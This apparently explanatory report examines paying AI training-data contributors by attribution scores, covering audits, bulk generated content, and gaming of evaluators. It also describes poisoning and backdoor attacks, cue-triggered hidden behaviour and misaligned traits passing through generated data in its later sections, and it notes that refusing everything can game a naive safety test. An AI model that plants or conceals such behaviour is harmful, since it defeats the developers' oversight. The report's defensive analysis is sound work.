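Karchmer and colleagues propose an audit, based on retraining, that compares the error of the company's scores with the lowest error that any scores of the same type could achieve. The company does most of the work, and the auditor spot-checks it. The auditor could instead just retrain the model on a few random subsets of the data and check the scores' predictions, but might then accept an error of 0.22 without knowing that honest scores would have had an error of 0.022.

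The number of models the auditor must train grows with 1/ε², where ε is the largest excess error the auditor will tolerate, so halving ε requires four times as many models. The number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. This is a big improvement on calculating the scores from scratch, but few auditors could afford to retrain a large language model even a few times. Both sides must also agree on the training data, the architecture and the objective. If the agreed procedure included the fine-tuning and unlearning, retraining would measure what the authors' books contributed to the finished model, however small their gradients had become.

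Cryptography could make some checks possible without retraining. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *ZK-Value* (2026) describes a system that uses such proofs to let outsiders verify data values without seeing private data, such as patient records from a group of hospitals. Each party also commits to the data it contributed, so it can't substitute different data later. The system would expose false calculations, but not a correct calculation on a manipulated model. Yadav and colleagues suggest proofs that the company trained the model honestly. Those would protect authors only if somebody defined honest training, because a company could otherwise prove that it followed a procedure designed to lower authors' scores.

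Agreeing on the measure before training would stop the company from choosing the validation set that gives the lowest bill. The agreement could also list the data the company owns and the kinds of post-training it may use. An auditor could apply Tamine and colleagues' robustness check to see how much the ranking depends on the chosen mix of utilities. The parties could then negotiate most carefully where the ranking depends heavily on that mix.

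However, contributors can also exploit a measure they know in advance, so Sim and colleagues keep part of it hidden. An independent body could resolve the conflict by choosing the validation examples itself, publishing a digital fingerprint of them before training and revealing them after the payments. Everyone could then confirm that the examples hadn't changed. Secrecy gives less protection against the company. In Yadav and colleagues' tests, manipulated models also raised the chosen examples' scores on test images that the attacker hadn't used, especially when more top places were available. The attack on the NanoGPT authors worked without any knowledge of the measure.

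Calculating the scores during training may be more effective. In-Run Data Shapley does this by adding up each example's effect as the model trains, so a book would keep credit for what the model had already learned from it, even if its gradients later became small. Useful fine-tuning on the book should raise the author's pay instead of lowering it. Nobody appears to have tested this against a company that wants to pay less, and an auditor would still need reliable records of every training step.

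## What paid contributors would add to training data, and the risks for safety

If payments continue for years, people will start producing data with the scores in mind. They might supply material that AI companies lack, or fill the training data with work that earns money but teaches a model little. The existing schemes are too new to show which is more likely. The evidence comes instead from economic models, from music streaming, where payment already depends on use, and from experiments that trained models on harmful data. None of it directly tests payment by measured contribution, so any conclusions drawn from it about these schemes are inferences.

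### Floods of generated work

AI-generated work costs almost nothing to make, so a company that pays by volume gives people a reason to submit it in bulk. Wee Chaimanowong warns in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that these submissions could harm later models. Models that train on the output of earlier models can lose quality and variety, a process called model collapse.

Chaimanowong models a content platform where each creator can make one work. Making it by hand costs money, and the result matches the creator's own taste. Using AI is free, but the result is a random draw from what the AI tends to produce. The platform can't tell the two apart. A work earns its creator

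(1 − γ) × (p / q)^α

Here γ is the platform's share of revenue, p is the proportion of consumers who want that kind of work, and q is the proportion of works of that kind. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly scarcity raises earnings.

In one example, half of consumers want one kind of picture, half want another, and α is 1/2. Suppose a picture earns its creator $15 when supply matches demand, and drawing one by hand also costs $15. The AI produces the first kind 90% of the time. If every creator used it, a picture of the first kind would earn 15 × √(0.5/0.9) = $11.18, and one of the second kind would earn 15 × √(0.5/0.1) = $33.54. The average AI picture would earn $13.42, while someone who drew the second kind by hand would make $18.54 after costs. According to the model's formulas, about 5% of all creators would go back to drawing by hand before this advantage disappeared.

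To raise that figure, Chaimanowong proposes a flat bonus for every work whose ordinary revenue reaches a threshold. The platform needs no AI detector because it looks only at revenue. People who draw the scarce kind on purpose always receive the bonus, while an AI user receives it one time in ten. In this example, the platform profits most from a bonus of about $9, at which about 20% of creators draw by hand. But about three in ten of the pictures that earn the bonus are AI pictures that happened to be of the scarce kind.

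If the AI produced the second kind 20% of the time instead of 10%, nobody would draw by hand without a bonus. A bonus large enough to change that would cost the platform more than it brought in, so the platform would earn the most by offering no bonus and letting everyone use AI. A platform that seeks only profit may therefore stop supporting human work as AI improves, even if future models would benefit from that work.

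Chaimanowong also simulated ten periods in which each new AI model trained on the previous period's works. Most consumers had tastes near −2 or +2 on a scale. Without a bonus, the works drifted towards 0, which few consumers wanted. With a bonus that had a low enough threshold, works remained clustered near both −2 and +2, and the best of the three bonus rules earned the platform about 8% more over the ten periods than paying no bonus.

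These results are modelled and assume that revenue comes from real consumers, which is not always true in music streaming. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the French streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) put the figure at 75,000 in April, up from 10,000 just over a year earlier. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, partly because Deezer leaves them out of its recommendations. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, and Deezer excludes such streams from royalty payments.

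Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). If generated tracks had the same share of streams in 2025 as they do now, those tracks accounted for at most about a third of the fraud, since 85% of 3% is about 2.6% of all streams. Pay per use therefore attracts fraud with or without AI, but AI gives fraudsters an almost free supply of tracks. Deezer has a commercial interest in the problem because it licenses its detection technology to other companies, but it can also observe its own streams most directly.

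A contributor to an AI music model could try something similar by generating songs that draw on their own work. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each add $4 a month to a pool, and the company divides the pool equally among all the songs they generate. Ordinary subscribers generate 100 songs each. One contributor pays $8 for a subscription and generates 10,000 songs in the style of their own catalogue. If the catalogue receives half the credit for each song, the contributor collects about $182. If the company instead divided each subscriber's $4 among the people who contributed to that subscriber's songs, the contributor would receive $2.

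Attribution scores don't remove the incentive to submit work in bulk either. If a generated article costs a hundredth of a cent to make and earns a tenth of a cent, a million articles make a $900 profit. With a minimum score for payment, similar to Chaimanowong's revenue threshold, those articles would earn nothing. But the minimum would also exclude honest writers whose works each have a small effect.

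### Writing for the evaluator

Burnat and Davidson list selecting examples to suit the evaluator's validation set as a form of manipulation. Unlike altering a file to inflate its score, this can be done with genuine, correct examples, because the contributor only has to choose ones the test is likely to cover.

Contributors may be able to earn more just by copying the style of the test. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, explain that scores based on a single test example tend to favour training data that shares that example's wording or form. Suppose a company tests its model on multiple-choice questions about nursing. A publisher could rewrite its nursing handbook as multiple-choice quizzes and might earn more, even if the model's advice to nurses got no better. This is an inference, since the paper examined which examples score highest, not how paid contributors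 respond. Contributors might also write genuine but odd material, since unusual examples tend to score high.

If payments depend on what users ask for, contributors have a reason to write about whatever is popular. The Shapley value weakens this incentive because it pays little for redundant data. Suppose answers about a popular television series earn their contributors a total of $1,000 a month, while answers about repairing old looms earn theirs $50. If a hundred people have already written near-identical articles about the series, each earns about $10. A newcomer would earn more by writing about looms, even after splitting the $50 with the one person who already does. In Chaimanowong's model, scarcity similarly leads creators to return to the kind of picture that the AI rarely produces.

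This is one of the best arguments for paying by contribution instead of by volume. But the advantage depends on the measure. If no user asks about looms and no test question is about them, the article earns nothing, however rare it is. Some of the faster methods may also weaken the protection, because they score each document separately.

### Safety data that earns little

Some training data teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty or advise caution. If the company measures only capability, the people who contribute this data may earn nothing. Suppose Publisher A supplies mathematics textbooks, and a group of doctors and security experts writes examples of good refusals. The table gives invented scores for models trained on each combination.

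| Training data | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 10 | 0 |
| Refusals only | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 9 | 6 |

Adding the refusals to the textbooks lowers capability by a point because the model declines a few harmless questions. The Shapley values for capability alone are 9.5 for the textbooks and −0.5 for the refusals. If the company has $75 to pay and counts negative values as zero, the publisher gets all the money. If capability and safety are weighted equally, the values become 4.75 and 2.75, so the publisher gets $47.50 and the experts get $27.50.

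The experts would then have a reason to make the model refuse more often. If the safety test counts only refusals, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous to the test, such as how to kill a computer process, would help prevent this. The company could also exploit the safety term by choosing a test that its own data already teaches the model to pass, which would leave little credit for anyone else.

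A contributor with two accounts could get paid to fix a problem they created. Suppose one account supplies dangerous advice that lowers the safety score by 4 points, and the other supplies refusals that cancel the damage but have no other effect. The Shapley values are −2 and 2. The combined data leaves the score unchanged, but a company that counts negative values as zero pays for 2 points. The company could prevent this by adding up each owner's values before setting negative totals to zero, provided it knows who owns the accounts.

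Useful safety data may also look harmful. A written refusal to give instructions for making a weapon, with reasons, shares many words with the instructions themselves. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary ones and requires detectors to avoid removing safety-aligned data by mistake. A company that cut pay for apparently harmful data could mistakenly penalize people who contributed useful safety data.

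Underpayment might do little damage if AI companies buy safety data separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, note that companies usually choose their post-training data, which can include refusals, privately. The risk is greater for published writing that happens to teach good habits, such as a medical column whose writer points out when the evidence is weak. Companies don't order such columns as safety data, so the writer's pay would depend on the general measure of contribution. How much this would matter in a real scheme is unknown.

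### Poisoned documents

Some contributors may want to harm the model. They could poison it, which means planting documents in the training data to give it behaviour that its developer doesn't want. This behaviour can stay hidden until a particular cue appears in the model's input.

Experiments show that poisoning a model can take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), it took almost the same number of poisoned documents to affect models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on up to 20 times as much clean data. If this holds for even larger models, the share of training data an attacker needs to poison shrinks as datasets grow.

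Hu and colleagues trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters and poisoned at most 0.1% of the initial training text. The hidden behaviour survived clean post-training and was more common in larger models. After initial training, the poisoned models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks were within one percentage point of the clean models'. A company measuring only capability would therefore have no reason to reduce a poisoner's pay, and the poisoner could earn normal royalties on the harmless documents submitted alongside the poisoned ones.

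### Traits that pass through generated data

Contributors who use AI to write their data can also pass on unwanted behaviour without knowing it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to prefer owls, had it generate sequences containing only numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

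Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned model, one that behaved in harmful ways its developers didn't want, solve school mathematics problems. They removed wrong answers and any visible signs of misalignment, then fine-tuned another model on the remaining solutions. About 8% of that model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

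The effect occurred only when both models came from the same base model or from closely matched ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it as fragile. The transfer of preferences, such as a love of cats, disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set, and it usually weakened when the instructions to the model changed between training and testing. However, in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a modified version could pass preferences between different families of models, even after strong screening of the text. In that study, the strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned data, unlike in the experiments where the number of documents mattered.

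*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that the prompts used to generate data, as well as the choice of model, affect which traits pass to the next model. Most safety scores fell after training on such data. The paper covers fine-tuning, and its results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

The most likely case under a payment scheme is a contributor who writes articles with an AI company's chatbot and sells them to the same company for fine-tuning. The chatbot and the model being fine-tuned may then share a base model, the condition Cloud and colleagues identified. Most chatbots don't have strong harmful traits to pass on, so the danger from any one contributor is probably small. It could grow if thousands of people used the same chatbot and it had an unnoticed fault.

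### Whether paid intake makes contamination more likely

Poisoners don't need a payment scheme, because AI companies already train on the public web, where anyone can publish. But a scheme that promises to train on accepted work makes it more certain that poisoned documents will reach the training data, which Hu and colleagues assume. It could also attract people who don't want to harm the model but submit unsafe material for the money.

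Identity checks and contracts also reduce the risk, because the company knows who supplied each document, can take legal action, and can leave out everything from an offending supplier when it trains the next model. These measures are less useful against someone who needs only a few documents and can take over an honest contributor's account. They also can't stop contributors from unknowingly passing on an AI model's traits, although a contract could require contributors to disclose which model they used and how they prompted it.

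The overall effect probably depends on what the paid data replaces. Contamination should become less likely if a company trains on work from identified contributors instead of anonymous web pages, but more likely if it keeps the web pages and adds submissions from anyone who opens an account. None of these experiments compares the two approaches.

### Using attribution to find harmful data

The same scores that set payments can help a company find data that makes its model behave badly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with examples of harmful career advice. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers about unrelated subjects too. In the main test, about 45% of answers were misaligned with all the examples included. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this, but removing the fifth with the highest influence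 scores lowered it to about 40%. Removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%.

The scores were therefore informative, but a company couldn't prevent misalignment by rejecting the worst contributors. Low-scoring examples were still harmful, and training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. Scores from one model were also less useful for filtering another model's data, so a company might have to recalculate them for each new model.

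A content classifier can be better than attribution at spotting bad examples. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, a classifier called WildGuard separated them almost perfectly, while the influence scores used for attribution made more mistakes. An AI company could run the classifier first and use attribution only on data that looks harmless.

Kowal and colleagues developed a method that depends less on wording. It measures each training example's effect on a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery, rather than the effect on one answer. They tested it on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait. A simpler version took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with about 19 minutes for influence functions. *Detecting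 and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) also obtained safer models by retraining on filtered data.

All these methods can trace only behaviours that somebody has already seen or thought to look for, so they miss hidden ones. Once a hidden behaviour appears, however, paid data has an advantage over ordinary web data, because payment records link each suspicious document to an account and to everything else that account supplied.

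### Flat fees, commissioned data and screening

The risks would change if AI companies bought data in other ways. The table's second column describes the evidence for each risk under payment by measured contribution. The other columns contain inferences about the alternatives.

| Risk | Evidence | Flat fees | Commissioned data | Screening before payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods of generated work | Modelled for a content platform; observed in music streaming | Higher with a fee per work; low with one fee for an existing catalogue | Low, because the buyer sets the quantity | Lower while the detector works |
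| Writing for the evaluator | Inferred | Low, because there is no score to raise | Suppliers write for the buyer's instructions | Suppliers write to pass the screen |
| Too little safety data | Inferred | Pays as much as for other data | The buyer can order it | Might reject useful data by mistake |
| Poisoning and inherited traits | Demonstrated in experiments; the effect of payment is inferred | Still present | Lower if the buyer knows its suppliers | Finds obvious cases but can miss hidden ones |

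A single fee for an existing catalogue avoids most of the bad incentives but gives the owner no reason to add anything new. Commissioning is the most direct way to get refusals, medical advice or text in a neglected language. But the buyer has to know what the model lacks, whereas an open scheme can bring in useful material that nobody thought to order. Commissioned writers who earn a fixed amount per item also have a reason to use AI to write them.

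Screening can be very accurate against known tools. Deezer reports that its detector misses about two in every 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 generated tracks a day, about 180 would still get through. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the company's researchers have acknowledged the tool detects only songs from certain generators, so people can get around it. Deezer has since said that it can detect some generated music without examples from the generator that made it.

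Hidden traits are harder to screen for because the text may contain nothing wrong. Besides screening the text, Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where the data came from and auditing the model after training. Their audits sometimes detected these traits, but did worse when the traits appeared only after a cue. A company could also hold back part of each payment until the audit is complete. This would discourage people who submit bad data for money, but it wouldn't deter someone who wants to damage the model.
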